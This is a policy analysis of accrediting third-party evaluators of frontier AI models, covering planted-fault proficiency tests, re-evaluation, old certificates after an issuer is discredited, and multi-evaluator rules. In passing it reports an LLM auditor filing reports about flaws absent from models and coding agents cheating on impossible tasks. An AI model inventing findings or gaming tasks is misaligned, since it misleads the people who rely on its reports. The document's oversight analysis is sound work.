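Ten guesses per model is generous. If a test includes only faulty models and doesn't penalize wrong guesses, an evaluator can score well by reporting every fault it can think of.

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, show that an auditor can find nearly every planted flaw and still file many reports that fail verification. They trained 8 models to predict outcomes for stroke patients and made 24 copies with one planted flaw each, such as a risk factor with its effect reversed. GPT-6 Astra audited every model three times. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs (96%), but 60% of the 1,089 problem reports that a program could check failed the check. Most of the failed reports described real features of the model that were too small to count, but 15% of all checkable reports described something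 that was not in the model. A regulator receiving these reports would have trouble telling which ones mattered.

A proficiency test therefore needs clean models as well. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) describes one such test, run by a provider of verification software, that raised no false alarms on 60 clean cases. That result rules out a false-alarm rate above about 5% with 95% confidence, since 0.95⁶⁰ is just under 5%. But the test's four types of fault differed from those an audit of AI agents would have to find.

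### Ten faults and a pass mark of eight

Suppose an accreditor gives an evaluator 10 models with one planted fault each, and requires it to find at least 8. If the evaluator finds each fault with probability p, independently of the others, then

P(pass) = 45p⁸(1 − p)² + 10p⁹(1 − p) + p¹⁰,

where the three terms are the chances of finding exactly 8, 9 and 10 faults. A test with 40 faults and a pass mark of 32 sets the same standard of 80% but separates good evaluators from bad ones much better.

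| Share of faults the evaluator finds | Passes with 8 of 10 | Passes with 32 of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 93% | 98% |
| 75% | 53% | 30% |
| 60% | 17% | 0.6% |

On a test with 10 planted faults, a good evaluator fails about one time in 14, and a poor one passes about one time in six. If the poor evaluator can take three different tests and keep its best result, its chance of passing rises to 42%. An accreditor should therefore limit retakes or count all the results together. A longer test would be better, but each new fault takes work to plant, and evaluators can practise on published models such as those of Sheshadri and colleagues.

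These figures apply only to faults like the planted ones, so the mix of faults in the test can matter more than the pass mark. Suppose an evaluator finds 90% of crude faults, such as open sabotage, but only 30% of subtle ones. It would pass a test with 10 crude faults 93% of the time, but a test with five faults of each kind only about 11% of the time. If the faults in real models are subtle, an evaluator certified by the first test would miss 70% of them.

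Nobody knows the right mix of faults to plant, because nobody has a representative collection of dangerous faults from frontier models. Planted faults may also be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues note that the narrow training used to plant them changes a small, recognisable part of a model, whereas a fault that emerged during ordinary training might be more diffuse. Accreditors could at least vary the method of planting, add faults from recent incidents and report results separately for each type. A pass would then be evidence that an evaluator has specific skills, and failure to find crude faults would be strong evidence of incompetence.

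A proficiency test is much worse at detecting dependence, because an evaluator that knows it is being tested will assign its best people and has no client to please. The accreditor could avoid this by arranging for a developer to submit a planted model as if it were an ordinary assignment. The developer would have to keep the secret from an evaluator it works with regularly, which would be difficult, but the approach is probably worth trying occasionally.

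### A second evaluation of a random sample

The accreditor could match Gujarat's repeat measurements most closely by choosing some certificates at random and paying another evaluator to repeat the work. Brundage and colleagues suggest such repetition as one way for an "auditor of auditors" to check quality. They also want published figures on how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence.

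A 20% sample would be too small for evaluators that sign few certificates. An IVO with two very large developers as clients would write at least four reports a year under the FRONTIER Act. If each of four reports had a 20% chance of selection, the accreditor would have a 59% chance (1 − 0.8⁴) of checking at least one. Raising the selection chance to 50% would increase this to 94%. The accreditor would then repeat about six of the industry's 12 or so reports a year, at a cost that is high but small relative to the companies' revenue.

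Interpreting a disagreement is harder than paying for the second evaluation. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, studied Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour in another and further models score the result from 1 to 10. They measured how often coding agents cheated on impossible tasks. When they gave the auditing model information from a related benchmark, the average score for one pair of models rose from 1.7 to 6.1. When they gave it a real codebase, the average for another pair fell from 4.8 to 1.3. The models under test were the same in each comparison. If Alder reported a score of 1.7 and a second evaluator 6.1, both could have worked honestly and competently.

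The second evaluator should therefore first repeat Alder's procedure exactly, with the same prompts, tools and scoring. A large discrepancy at this stage suggests carelessness or invented results, if someone has measured how much scores vary between identical runs. The second evaluator should then test the model by its own methods, without having seen Alder's conclusions. If it finds a serious danger only at this stage, Alder's scope was probably too narrow. Agreement at both stages is reassuring but not conclusive, because both evaluators can miss the same danger.

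This would probably expose invented or careless measurements, but it would work much less well for an estimate that the risk of catastrophe is low. If METR and another evaluator disagreed about that risk, the accreditor might have no better method than theirs for deciding who was right.

### Insiders and incident reports

Before the experiment in Gujarat began, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told Duflo and colleagues that the audits were unreliable. The regulator therefore gave most reports only a cursory review. It did not know which reports were false, but an employee who had seen an auditor fill in readings without taking samples could have told it.

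Whistleblowers may be the best source on fraud and pressure from clients, since the files may show no sign of either. Staff at an AI evaluator would know if a manager had softened a finding after a call from the developer. The accreditor should let staff report to it directly and require that no confidentiality agreement prevent this. Anonymity would be hard to protect in an organisation with a dozen staff, so protection against dismissal and blacklisting would matter more. Because an insider can be mistaken or hold a grudge, the accreditor should treat a complaint as a reason to inspect the files, not as proof.

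Incident reports come from outside the evaluator. To use them, the accreditor would match each incident to the certificate in force at the time and check whether it covered that model, configuration and type of harm. Brundage and colleagues recommend a review after every serious incident. If the incident fell outside the certificate's scope, reviewers should check whether the scope was reasonable, because an unreasonably narrow scope is the main sign that an evaluator tests too little.

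A single incident is weak evidence that an evaluator is careless, but a series can be informative. Suppose that incidents follow 5% of a careful evaluator's certificates and 20% of a careless one's. If incidents followed 3 of Alder's 17 certificates, that record would be about 6 times as likely for a careless evaluator as for a careful one. But if only one evaluator in ten is careless, the chance that Alder is careless would be about 39%. Alder might also have had riskier clients, or clients that reported incidents more honestly.

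Such comparisons need incidents that happen fairly often, like leaks of customer data or coding agents that delete files. For biological weapons, an accreditor could instead count near misses, such as cases where someone got past a model's safeguards but no attack followed. Developers see most of these first, so the accreditor would depend on them to report evidence against the evaluators they had chosen.

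## What happens to existing certificates when an issuer loses its authority

An accreditor that has good evidence against an evaluator can withdraw the evaluator's authority. After this step, called distrust, no one should accept new certificates from the evaluator, but the status of its existing certificates remains unsettled. Most of them may be sound, but a certificate doesn't show whether the work behind it was careful. A trustworthy timestamp can show which signatures predate a key theft, but unreliable judgement seldom begins on a known date, so the accreditor needs another way to decide which certificates relying parties may keep using.

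### Four rules for old certificates

The harshest rule is immediate invalidity, under which all the issuer's certificates stop being valid on the day it loses its authority. No fraudulent certificate stays trusted, and software only has to check whether the issuer is authorised today. EBSI's check already works much like this, because it requires an accreditation that is in force now. A scheme can therefore end up with this rule through its software, without anyone deciding that it is fair. Most of the harm falls on honest clients, and an accreditor may hesitate to withdraw an issuer's authority if that harm is large.

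With a cut-off date, certificates signed before that date remain valid until they expire, and relying parties reject later ones. This rule takes little effort to apply and disrupts few people. It makes most sense if something changed on that date, such as the evaluator's owner. If the evaluator had been careless for years, its earlier bad certificates remain valid until they expire.

With a grace period, all the old certificates stay valid for a fixed time while another issuer reviews each one. This gives clients time to find a replacement issuer, but meanwhile relying parties depend on work that the accreditor has just called unreliable. The period also has to be longer than the reviews take, or sound certificates will lapse before anyone reviews them.

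Individual review judges each certificate on its own evidence. It is the fairest rule and usually the slowest, and it requires evidence that the discredited issuer did not invent. It also requires a default for certificates awaiting review. They could stay valid until someone disproves them, which resembles a grace period with no end, or relying parties could reject them until someone confirms them, which resembles immediate invalidity with a right of appeal.

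### Symantec and Entrust

Symantec was one of the largest sellers of web certificates. In March 2017 Google's engineers accused it of failing to supervise partner companies that issued certificates in its name. The engineers thought at least 30,000 certificates were affected, while Symantec accepted that it had wrongly issued 127.

Chrome withdrew its trust in Symantec's web certificates in two stages. In April 2018 it began to reject those issued before 1 June 2016, and in October 2018 it rejected all the others from Symantec's old systems. The newer certificates were safer to accept for a few more months because Chrome had required Symantec to enter every new web certificate in public logs from 1 June 2016, so outsiders could check them for mistakes.

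DigiCert bought Symantec's certificate business in 2017 and issued replacement certificates from its own systems. Website owners had about 13 months between Google's final plan for ending trust in the old certificates and the last stage of that plan, and renewing a web certificate is quick. Even so, Mozilla postponed the last stage in Firefox from October to December 2018 because more than 1% of the million most popular websites still used the old certificates. A grace period ends on time only if the accreditor is willing to cut off those who are late.

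Chrome used a cut-off date for Entrust, another certificate authority. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (27 June 2024) cites six years of compliance failures and unmet promises to improve. Chrome would keep accepting Entrust's web certificates issued up to the end of 11 November 2024 and reject later ones. It would date each certificate by the transparency logs' signed timestamps, so Entrust could not avoid the cut-off by backdating them. DigiCert, a competitor of Entrust, lists slightly later cut-offs for Apple (15 November) and Mozilla (30 November).

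Entrust could keep issuing web certificates for 137 days after the announcement. Google pointed out that website owners could delay the effect by getting a new Entrust certificate before the deadline. Web certificates could last 398 days at the time, so one issued on the final day could remain valid until mid-December 2025, almost 18 months after the announcement. That was tolerable because Google objected to Entrust's conduct as a company and did not allege that the certificates already in use were false.

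Giving the same notice for an AI evaluator would be dangerous, because a developer could use those 137 days to obtain one last favourable certificate. The cut-off should therefore be the day of the announcement or earlier. Long certificate lifetimes increase the danger. Under the EU AI Act, certificates for some AI systems can last up to five years, according to Springlex's *Article 44 Certificates*, so a discredited body's certificate could remain in force for almost that long after the body lost its authority.

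### BF Borgers

On 3 May 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, permanently barred the audit firm BF Borgers and its owner from auditing companies that report to it. The firm had 369 clients whose filings between January 2021 and June 2023 relied on its work. According to the SEC (2024), at least 75% of these filings contained audits or reviews that broke professional standards. Staff had copied working papers from earlier years, changed the dates and recorded planning meetings that never took place. The firm and its owner agreed to pay $14 million in penalties without admitting or denying the findings.

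The ban took effect the same day. SEC's *Staff Statement on Issuer Disclosure and Reporting Obligations* (2024) explains that client companies had four business days to report that the firm had resigned or been dismissed. New filings could not include any audit report from BF Borgers, whatever its date, and a new auditor had to audit every financial year presented in them. A company whose next annual report covered two years might therefore have to pay for a second audit of the earlier year. The ban alone did not necessarily require companies to amend reports they had already filed, but they were to consider whether those reports had other deficiencies.

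The SEC treated BF Borgers's audits according to when someone used them rather than when the firm signed them. An audit from 2023 stayed on file as part of the 2023 report, but could not support a new filing in June 2024. The same rule would suit AI certificates well. An old certificate would remain as a record of what a hospital knew when it bought Model M, but would no longer be a reason for anyone else to buy it.

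The weakness is that people who have already acted on a certificate stay exposed. An investor who bought shares because of the 2023 report still held them, and the hospital would still be running the model. Kecia Williams Smith, an accounting professor, said in Bloomberg Tax's *Trump Media Auditor’s End Puts Corporate Clients in Market Void* (2024) that the firm's audit opinions "cannot be relied on, period". If she is right, the old filings were left alone for convenience rather than out of confidence in them.

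Clients also needed new auditors immediately because quarterly reports were due within weeks. The SEC let affected companies file up to 30 days late instead of the usual five, partly because there was "a finite number of qualified replacement accountants". Keohane (2024), in *Auditor changes roundup*, counted 149 clients leaving BF Borgers in the second quarter of 2024. Although 47 firms took on at least one of them, many were still looking for a new auditor. A failed AI evaluator would have far fewer clients, but perhaps only two or three other evaluators could replace it.

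### Equipment test laboratories

Before most electronic devices go on sale in the United States, a laboratory recognised by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has to test them. Rules published in the Federal Register (2025) bar laboratories that certain foreign governments own or control, and those that give false information about their owners. The FCC (2025) began by bringing proceedings against seven laboratories that September. A laboratory that loses recognition can take no part in the approval process, including the simpler procedure in which suppliers vouch for their own products, according to Cooley's *FCC Acts in Campaign Against ‘Bad’ Equipment Test Labs* (2025).

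On 13 November 2026 the FCC ended its recognition of a Shenzhen laboratory majority-owned by the Swiss testing company SGS, because a Chinese state-owned company held 15% of it, above the 10% limit. D'Attaray (2026), in *FCC Removes Chinese Lab From Device Testing Program Over State-Owned Stake*, reports that the FCC will refuse data from tests performed after that day, so earlier tests remain usable. This cut-off makes some sense because the FCC objected to the laboratory's owner rather than its measurements, and another laboratory can repeat a radio measurement if anyone doubts it. But an owner who might influence results after the cut-off could also have influenced them before it.

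Another laboratory, SLG-CPC of Dongguan, is a harder case because its results were false. The FCC's *In Latest ‘Bad Labs’ Move, Chairman Carr Announces Enforcement Action* (2026) describes 33 device registrations that relied on identical test reports, often for different products. The laboratory admitted the falsification and blamed poor internal review. The announcement identifies the 33 registrations but does not say what should happen to the devices, some of which are presumably in people's homes. A cut-off date would make little sense, because a report copied from one product is no evidence about another. The 33 devices need new tests, and somebody should check the laboratory's other reports.

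By June 2026 the FCC had refused or withdrawn recognition from 23 laboratories under its ownership rules. In October it voted to exclude all laboratories in countries that do not accept American ones, including China, starting in December 2028. *FCC bans Chinese labs from testing US electronics* (2026) quotes the FCC chair as saying that Chinese laboratories tested 82% of electronics in 2025 and American ones about 4%. The FCC could drop a single laboratory immediately, but it allowed two years to replace most of the industry's testing capacity.

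### PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified the company's quality system. French inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010 and sales stopped, but by then hundreds of thousands of women around the world had the implants.

Stopping sales immediately protected future patients but didn't help those who already had implants. In December 2011 the French government advised about 30,000 women to have their implants removed. A few weeks later, British experts looked at similar evidence and saw no need for routine removal. If a published model's certificate ended, people already running the model would face a similar choice about whether to keep using it.

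TÜV Rheinland kept its authority. The manufacturer, PIP, had deceived it, and courts spent years deciding how much TÜV should have noticed. TÜV had visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, without examining business records or ordering tests of the implants. In February 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine devices or read business records, but that they had to take all necessary steps to investigate when they had evidence of a possible fault. The court left liability to national law.

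Germany's highest civil court rejected one woman's claim in June 2017, but in February 2020, in a case brought by a health insurer, it accepted that a notified body could be liable for injuries to patients. A Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in May 2021, 11 years after sales had stopped, which was too late for a woman who needed surgery in 2012.

### Article 36 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's *Article 36* contains the fullest existing rule for AI certificates. It covers notified bodies, so it would not apply to most assessments of frontier models, but an accreditor could copy it.

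If a national authority suspects that a notified body no longer meets its obligations, it must investigate without delay and hear the body's side. It can then restrict, suspend or withdraw the body's authority, depending on how serious the failure is. The body has 10 days to tell its clients. The national authority must make sure the body's files are kept, and has three months to report on how the change affects existing certificates.

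| What has happened | When certificates stay valid | Time limits |
|---|---|---|
| The body chooses to stop work | Another body agrees in writing to take over | Nine months, by which time the new body must finish a full assessment |
| The authority suspends or restricts the body | The authority confirms that there is no risk and sets a timetable for repair; or it confirms that the body will issue no relevant certificates meanwhile, and someone can monitor the old ones | One month to confirm that there is no risk; if the body cannot monitor its old certificates, clients have three months to name a temporary replacement |
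| The authority withdraws the body's designation | The authority in the client's country confirms that there is no risk, and another body takes immediate responsibility | Nine months, with possible extensions of three months each; the new body must finish its assessment within 12 months |
| The body issued a certificate unduly | Never | The body must suspend or withdraw it within a period that the authority sets |

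The article therefore combines individual review, for certificates that the body should never have issued, with a conditional grace period for the others. The combination is sensible, but four details would cause trouble.

A certificate survives the withdrawal of its issuer's authority only if another body accepts responsibility for it immediately, before assessing anything. A careful evaluator might refuse, and the developer would then lose its certificate through no fault of its own. Taylor (2025), in *Euro Roundup*, reports that an association of notified bodies already fears a shortage of organisations able to review medical devices that use AI.

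The authority must also confirm that there is no risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. An official might be able to confirm this for software that sorts X-rays, but nobody could honestly do so for a frontier model. An accreditor would instead have to judge whether the known risks are low enough to leave until the review.

The authority has one month to make this finding after a suspension, but the article sets no deadline after a withdrawal, which is more serious. It also doesn't specify whether relying parties, such as insurers, should accept the certificates before the authority makes its finding.

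Extensions "shall not exceed 12 months in total". If this limit covers only the extensions, a certificate could remain valid for 21 months after the withdrawal. If it covers the whole period, the certificate could remain valid for 12. The wording supports the first reading, but the new body's deadline is also 12 months, which supports the second.

### The American bills

In the FRONTIER Act, now before the U.S. House of Representatives, neither section 3(c), on licensing rules, nor section 5, on assessments, has a rule on past reports from an issuer that has lost its authority. The New York State Assembly's A. 11636 has no such rule either, and only requires regulations on when and how the state may revoke a verifier's accreditation. Officials could probably add a rule through regulations under either bill.

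Without one, the FRONTIER Act would apparently release an evaluator that lost its licence from its duty to correct earlier favourable findings, because the bill defines an IVO as a licensed body. The duty would end just when the evaluator's old reports were most in doubt. The developer would need a new IVO, but section 5 gives it no time to find one before daily penalties begin. The Under Secretary could at least order another assessment to validate the old findings.

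The Minnesota Legislature's SF 4636 comes slightly closer to a rule. If the commissioner rejects a change to an IVO's methods, the IVO has 30 days to correct its plan and determine whether models need reassessment. This leaves the IVO to judge its own past work, and the provision doesn't cover the loss of a licence.

Minnesota's presumption against liability applies if a licensed IVO had verified the model "at the time of the plaintiff's alleged injury". The text does not make clear whether the licence must still be in force at that time or only when the IVO verified the model. If it must still be in force, revoking it would immediately end the protection for all of the IVO's clients. If it need only have been in force at verification, a dishonest IVO's clients would still be protected in court by its old verdicts. It would be better to settle this before a lawsuit depends on it.

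### Five models and two evaluators

Suppose Alder Testing loses its licence while five deployed models depend on its certificates, each of which has 52 weeks left. Only two other evaluators have the staff to review the models. Each can review one model at a time, and a review takes eight weeks. They finish two models in week 8, two in week 16 and the last in week 24. The average wait is (8 + 8 + 16 + 16 + 24) / 5 = 14.4 weeks.

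Suppose also that one of the five certificates is wrong and nobody knows which. Under individual review, the accreditor spends two weeks reading Alder's files, then suspends the two weakest certificates and sends those models to the reviewers first. Assume there is an 80% chance that the faulty certificate is one of these two.

| Rule | Average time the faulty certificate stays in force | Total time the four sound models spend without a certificate |
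|---|---|---|
| Immediate invalidity | 0 weeks | About 58 weeks |
| Cut-off on the day Alder loses its licence | 52 weeks | 0 weeks |
| Nine-month grace period | 14.4 weeks | 0 weeks |
| Individual review | 5.7 weeks | 9.6 weeks |

The cut-off date is clearly the worst at limiting the danger. Individual review looks best, but only because the files were informative. If they had been uninformative, the two suspended certificates would have had a 40% chance of including the faulty one. The faulty certificate would have stayed in force for about 13 weeks on average, little better than under the grace period, and sound models would have lost about 13 weeks.

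The choice between immediate invalidity and a grace period depends on how many certificates are wrong and how much each kind of mistake costs. Let q be the share of certificates that are wrong, h the weekly harm from leaving a wrong one in force, and l the weekly cost of leaving a sound model without one. Immediate invalidity is better if

qh > (1 − q)l.

If one certificate in five is wrong, immediate invalidity is right only if h is more than four times l. If three in four are wrong, h only has to be more than a third of l. For a biosecurity certificate, h could be so large that immediate invalidity would be right even if few certificates were wrong. This assumes that customers or regulators restrict a model that loses its certificate. Under the FRONTIER Act the developer could keep selling it, so immediate invalidity would cause smaller losses but also prevent less harm.

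The two remaining evaluators would also have other clients. If each could spare only half its staff, a review would take 16 weeks and the last would finish in week 48. A nine-month grace period, about 39 weeks, would expire nine weeks too soon. With ten models instead of five, the last review would finish in week 80. An accreditor should compute the backlog before it sets the length of the grace period. It should also choose the order of review, because every developer will want to go first. The most dangerous model should wait eight weeks at full staffing, rather than 24.

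Whether the new evaluator would look hard enough is less certain. *Re-doing the audit*, a study of companies that changed auditors, found that the new auditor was more likely to repeat the previous year's audit when there were concerns about the old auditor's work, or when finding mistakes could win it more of the old auditor's clients. These repeat audits strongly predicted later corrections to the accounts. PCAOB's *Data Points* reports that 29% of companies that had to reissue their accounts had changed auditor in the year before, compared with 11% of companies in general. New auditors finding old mistakes could explain this gap, but so could troubled companies changing auditors more often.

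If only two AI evaluators remained, they would have less reason to search for Alder's mistakes, since Alder's clients would have to choose one of them anyway. These developers might choose the more lenient one. The accreditor could prevent this by assigning the reviews itself.

### One bad file or fraud throughout

The right rule depends on why the issuer lost its authority. If a developer buys Alder, certificates issued before negotiations began are probably as reliable as before, so a cut-off date is reasonable. If new research makes Alder's methods obsolete, which is a ground for revocation under the FRONTIER Act, a grace period fits better, because the old results are incomplete rather than fabricated. The accreditor should still suspend any certificate that the new research directly contradicts.

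A single bad file may not justify distrusting an issuer. Suppose an inspector finds an invented result in one of Alder's 20 certificates, and Alder blames one employee, as many firms would whether or not it was true. The accreditor can test this claim by checking a random sample of the other 19 files. If four of those 19 were also false, a sample of six would have an 82% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of ten a 97% chance. Finding no false files would support Alder's account but not prove it.

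When an issuer's fraud is pervasive, as it was at BF Borgers, relying parties should reject each of its certificates until someone shows that it is right. A developer with independent evidence could ask for a quick individual review. If the issuer had only an isolated lapse, its certificates can stand until someone shows them to be wrong.

That evidence should not come only from the failed evaluator. A reviewer who read BF Borgers' copied working papers without comparing them with earlier years might have found them reassuring. Searching the whole archive for copied passages with software would have exposed both BF Borgers and SLG-CPC, but it would not expose an evaluator that fabricated new material each time. The developer's server records could show whether Alder sent the 3,000 requests its report described, though the developer has an interest in defending the certificate.

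The U.S. House bill would require both the developer and the IVO to keep each report and its supporting materials for at least five years, so investigators could compare the two sets. Minnesota's bill would require IVOs to keep records for ten years. New York's would require the developer, but not the verifier, to keep the verifier's report for five years. A bankrupt evaluator may neglect its archive whatever the law requires, so it would be safer to deposit a copy with the accreditor when the evaluator signs.

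### Hearings

An evaluator deserves a chance to respond before it loses its authority. The Shenzhen laboratory received notice in May 2026, the formal proceeding opened in July, and the decision came in November. The laboratory argued that its Chinese shareholder did not control it, because SGS appointed seven of its ten directors and chose its general manager. According to D'Attaray, the FCC answered that the 15% stake exceeded the limit regardless. The numerical limit made the case easy to decide, though it may have been too crude to measure influence. Disputes over whether an evaluator's judgement is unreliable will take much longer to settle.

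Six months is also about the longest interval that the FRONTIER Act allows between an IVO's reports. If Alder's certificates lasted that long, every one in force at the start of such a proceeding would have expired by the end, but Alder would have replaced them with new ones unless someone had stopped it. The accreditor should therefore be able to suspend an evaluator's power to sign new certificates as soon as it has serious evidence, and hold a hearing within weeks.

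Section 3(c) of the FRONTIER Act does not itself guarantee an IVO a hearing before it loses its licence, but general US administrative law provides some protection. Except in cases of wilful misconduct or urgent public need, a federal agency must give a licence holder written notice and a chance to correct the problem before beginning proceedings to revoke the licence.

The evaluator's clients need their own hearing because their interests differ from the evaluator's. Alder might settle its case quickly to avoid a larger fine, as BF Borgers did, and leave its clients to learn from news reports that their certificates were worthless. A developer should be able to argue that its certificate is sound even if Alder has stopped defending it.

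### Who pays for a failed evaluator

The FRONTIER Act's immunity would protect most failed IVOs from the kind of claim that TÜV Rheinland faced. The immunity depends on whether the IVO was licensed at the time of the assessment, so losing the licence later would not end it.

The immunity covers losses from a catastrophe but not the cost of replacing a worthless report, so a developer could still sue Alder for the price of a new assessment if their contract allowed it and Alder had any money left. BF Borgers' penalties went to the government, while its former clients had to hire new auditors.

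An accreditor could avoid some of this by requiring each evaluator to post a bond, a sum held in reserve for its clients. At Brundage and colleagues' prices for the least demanding audit, replacing five certificates would cost $1.5 million to $3 million. A large accounting firm could easily set that aside, but a nonprofit with a dozen staff probably could not. The accreditor might therefore have to pool the risk through a levy on developers. The levy would pay for the reviews but would not give a third evaluator the staff to carry them out.

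## The single point of trust and the use of several issuers

When Alder Testing lost its licence in the last example, only two other evaluators could take over its clients. An accreditor that foresees this may keep a bad evaluator because too few others could replace it. The seventh premise, that no single body's failure can defeat the scheme, rules out this dependence. Authorising several evaluators is the obvious way to satisfy the premise, but it can be worse than having one if a developer needs only one favourable verdict, and it may help little if the evaluators all make the same mistakes.

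### Five bodies that can fail alone

If relying parties accept a certificate from any accredited evaluator, at least five bodies are single points of trust.

| Body | A failure that is enough by itself |
|---|---|
| Evaluator | It passes an unsafe model |
| Accreditor | It authorises a fraudulent evaluator, or keeps one it should have removed |
| Registry operator | It lists an evaluator that nobody authorised, or leaves a removed one on the list |
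| Author of the standard | It overlooks a danger, so careful evaluators certify models that have it |
| Developer | It shows every evaluator a safer model than the one it deploys, or withholds the records that matter |

The developer differs from the other four because it is the party under examination and may gain from the failure. Brundage and colleagues note that developers usually grant access through individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees, and that they can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment. A second evaluator adds little if it sees the same selection of documents as the first.

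Reducing reliance on one point of trust can increase reliance on another. The FRONTIER Act would let each IVO propose its own methods, so no single standard-setter could mislead them all. But the Under Secretary would judge every IVO's plan, so a problem that office failed to recognize would affect the whole market.

Moving the records to a ledger with ten thousand copies removes none of the five. If the accreditor authorises a fraudulent evaluator, all ten thousand copies will show the fraud as authorised. The copies protect against an operator that loses the list or secretly alters an old entry, but the operator still controls what goes onto it. A ledger changes only the part of Suzuki and Abe's model that they call Logistics, which covers how the information needed for checking is stored and delivered. It does not change the part they call Constitution, which covers whom a community recognises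 as issuers and where its trust originates.

### Arthur Andersen and the evaluator too important to remove

Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, was one of five accounting firms that audited nearly all large American companies. In June 2002 a jury convicted it of obstructing justice over the destruction of Enron documents, and it soon stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but the firm did not recover.

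Four large audit firms remained. GAO's *Public Accounting Firms* (2003), a report by the investigative office of the US Congress, found that they audited over 78% of American public companies, and 99% if companies are weighted by sales. Andersen's collapse and earlier mergers, in the 1980s and 1990s, had both reduced the number of large firms. According to Accounting Today, 88% of the public companies that GAO surveyed would not consider using a smaller firm. GAO worried that the four survivors might come to believe they were "too few to fail".

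They had some reason to. In 2005 KPMG, one of the four, admitted to selling fraudulent tax shelters. It agreed to pay $456 million and avoided a prosecution that could have left only three firms.

The same four firms still dominate the audit market. PLANSPONSOR's *No Action Needed for Public Co. Audit Market Dominance* (2008) summarises a later GAO study, in which 82% of the largest companies said they had a choice of three auditors or fewer and about 60% thought competition insufficient. GAO nevertheless saw no compelling need for immediate action, partly because nobody agreed on how to reduce the concentration. CFO reported GAO's prediction that the concentration was "likely to continue".

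AI evaluation is starting out more concentrated than auditing became. Under the access agreements described above, METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so revoking its authority would interrupt scrutiny of two leading developers at once. The accreditor would also have to deal with the re-evaluation backlog. An evaluator that knows this has less reason to fear the accreditor, even if it never mentions it.

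More evaluators would help. If three evaluators share six developers equally and one loses its authority, each of the others must take on 50% more work. With six evaluators, the increase is 20%. But the GAO survey suggests that adding evaluators to a list isn't enough, because relying parties also have to be willing to accept them. An accreditor could build that willingness by assigning small evaluators some of the work before anyone needs them urgently.

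It could also use penalties short of removal, such as a ban on new clients or a requirement that another evaluator countersign. After Andersen, GAO advised holding partners and employees accountable where appropriate. That suits a fraud by a few people, but it would not help with an evaluator whose method is bad, because the method would remain after the people had left.

### Any one of five

Suppose each evaluator wrongly passes an unsafe model 5% of the time, and that their errors are independent. A developer with an unsafe model can hire five evaluators in turn and show customers the first favourable certificate it gets. The chance that at least one of n evaluators passes the model is

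P(false pass) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

which for p = 0.05 and n = 5 is 22.6%. Under this rule every additional evaluator makes the public less safe, although each is as careful as the last.

Certificate shopping of this kind depends on hiding the failures. If an unsafe model passes 5% of the time and a safe one 90% of the time, a single pass is 18 times as likely for a safe model as for an unsafe one, but four failures followed by a pass are about 450 times as likely for an unsafe model as for a safe one. A customer who sees only the last certificate would draw the wrong conclusion. The accreditor could therefore require evaluators to enter each engagement in the transparency log before they first access the model, and to record how it ended.

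The log would not reveal a developer that already knows which evaluator is lenient. Suppose four of the five evaluators wrongly pass unsafe models 2% of the time and the fifth does so 17% of the time. The average is still 5%, but a developer that goes straight to the fifth has a 17% chance of a false pass and usually leaves no earlier failures in the log. Random assignment would bring that chance back to 5%.

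### Two of three must agree

If relying parties instead require at least two of three evaluators to pass the model, the chance of a false pass is

3p²(1 − p) + p³,

or 0.7%. Unlike a threshold signature, which several people at Alder can give to one bad judgement, this rule fails only if at least two evaluators judge badly.

Stricter rules also reject more safe models. Suppose each of three evaluators independently fails a safe model 10% of the time. Requiring all three to pass it rejects 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, of safe models. A developer whose safe model is rejected loses months of sales, and patients or businesses go without a useful product. Requiring only two of the three to pass it rejects 2.8% of safe models, fewer than the 10% a single evaluator would reject.

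Three evaluations cost three times as much as one, but the accreditor can get the same result for less by hiring two evaluators and calling in a third only if they disagree. For a safe model they disagree 18% of the time, so the average is 2.18 evaluations instead of 3. At Brundage and colleagues' prices for the least demanding audit, the average cost is roughly $650,000 to $1.3 million. The disadvantage is that disputed cases take longer.

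A certificate signed by three issuers may still contain only one opinion on each danger. If Alder tests for cyberattacks, a second body for biological weapons and a third for loss of control, each is a single point of trust for its own subject. The consortia that Brundage and colleagues suggest, in which several specialists share an audit, would let the audit cover more subjects without providing a second opinion. The rule should therefore require two issuers to agree on each claim, at least for the most serious ones.

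### When evaluators err together

These figures assumed independent errors. Suppose instead that 3 of the 5 percentage points come from a shared cause, such as a flaw in a benchmark that every evaluator uses. With probability c = 0.03 the cause is present and all of them wrongly pass the model. Otherwise each errs independently with probability r, where

c + (1 − c)r = 0.05,

so r is about 2.1%. The chance that at least two of three wrongly pass the model is then

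c + (1 − c)[3r²(1 − r) + r³],

which is about 3.1%, more than four times the earlier figure.

| Rule | Unsafe model passes, independent errors | Unsafe model passes, 3 points shared | Safe model rejected, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluator | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Any one of five | 22.6% | 12.6% | 0.001% |
| Two of three | 0.7% | 3.1% | 2.8% |
| All three | 0.01% | 3.0% | 27% |

When the evaluators' errors share a cause, requiring all three to agree instead of two barely reduces false passes, because no number of evaluators can bring the rate below 3%. Making the evaluators less alike reduces false passes much more. If the accreditor cut the shared part of the error rate from 3 percentage points to 1, while each evaluator's total error rate stayed at 5%, the two-of-three rule would pass about 1.5% of unsafe models.

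Nobody has measured these rates for frontier AI, and the shared part could be larger or smaller than 3 points. But there are several reasons to expect it to be substantial.

### What AI evaluators have in common

Evaluators that use the same public benchmarks share the benchmarks' gaps, and developers can train against those benchmarks. Shared software can also give evaluators the same flaws. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes a testing toolkit called Inspect, and in June 2026 it began to release other parts of its evaluation software. Stein and colleagues recommend building the field through standards like Inspect. That would make good tests cheaper and results easier to compare, but a bug in a widely used scoring program would affect the results of everyone who used it.

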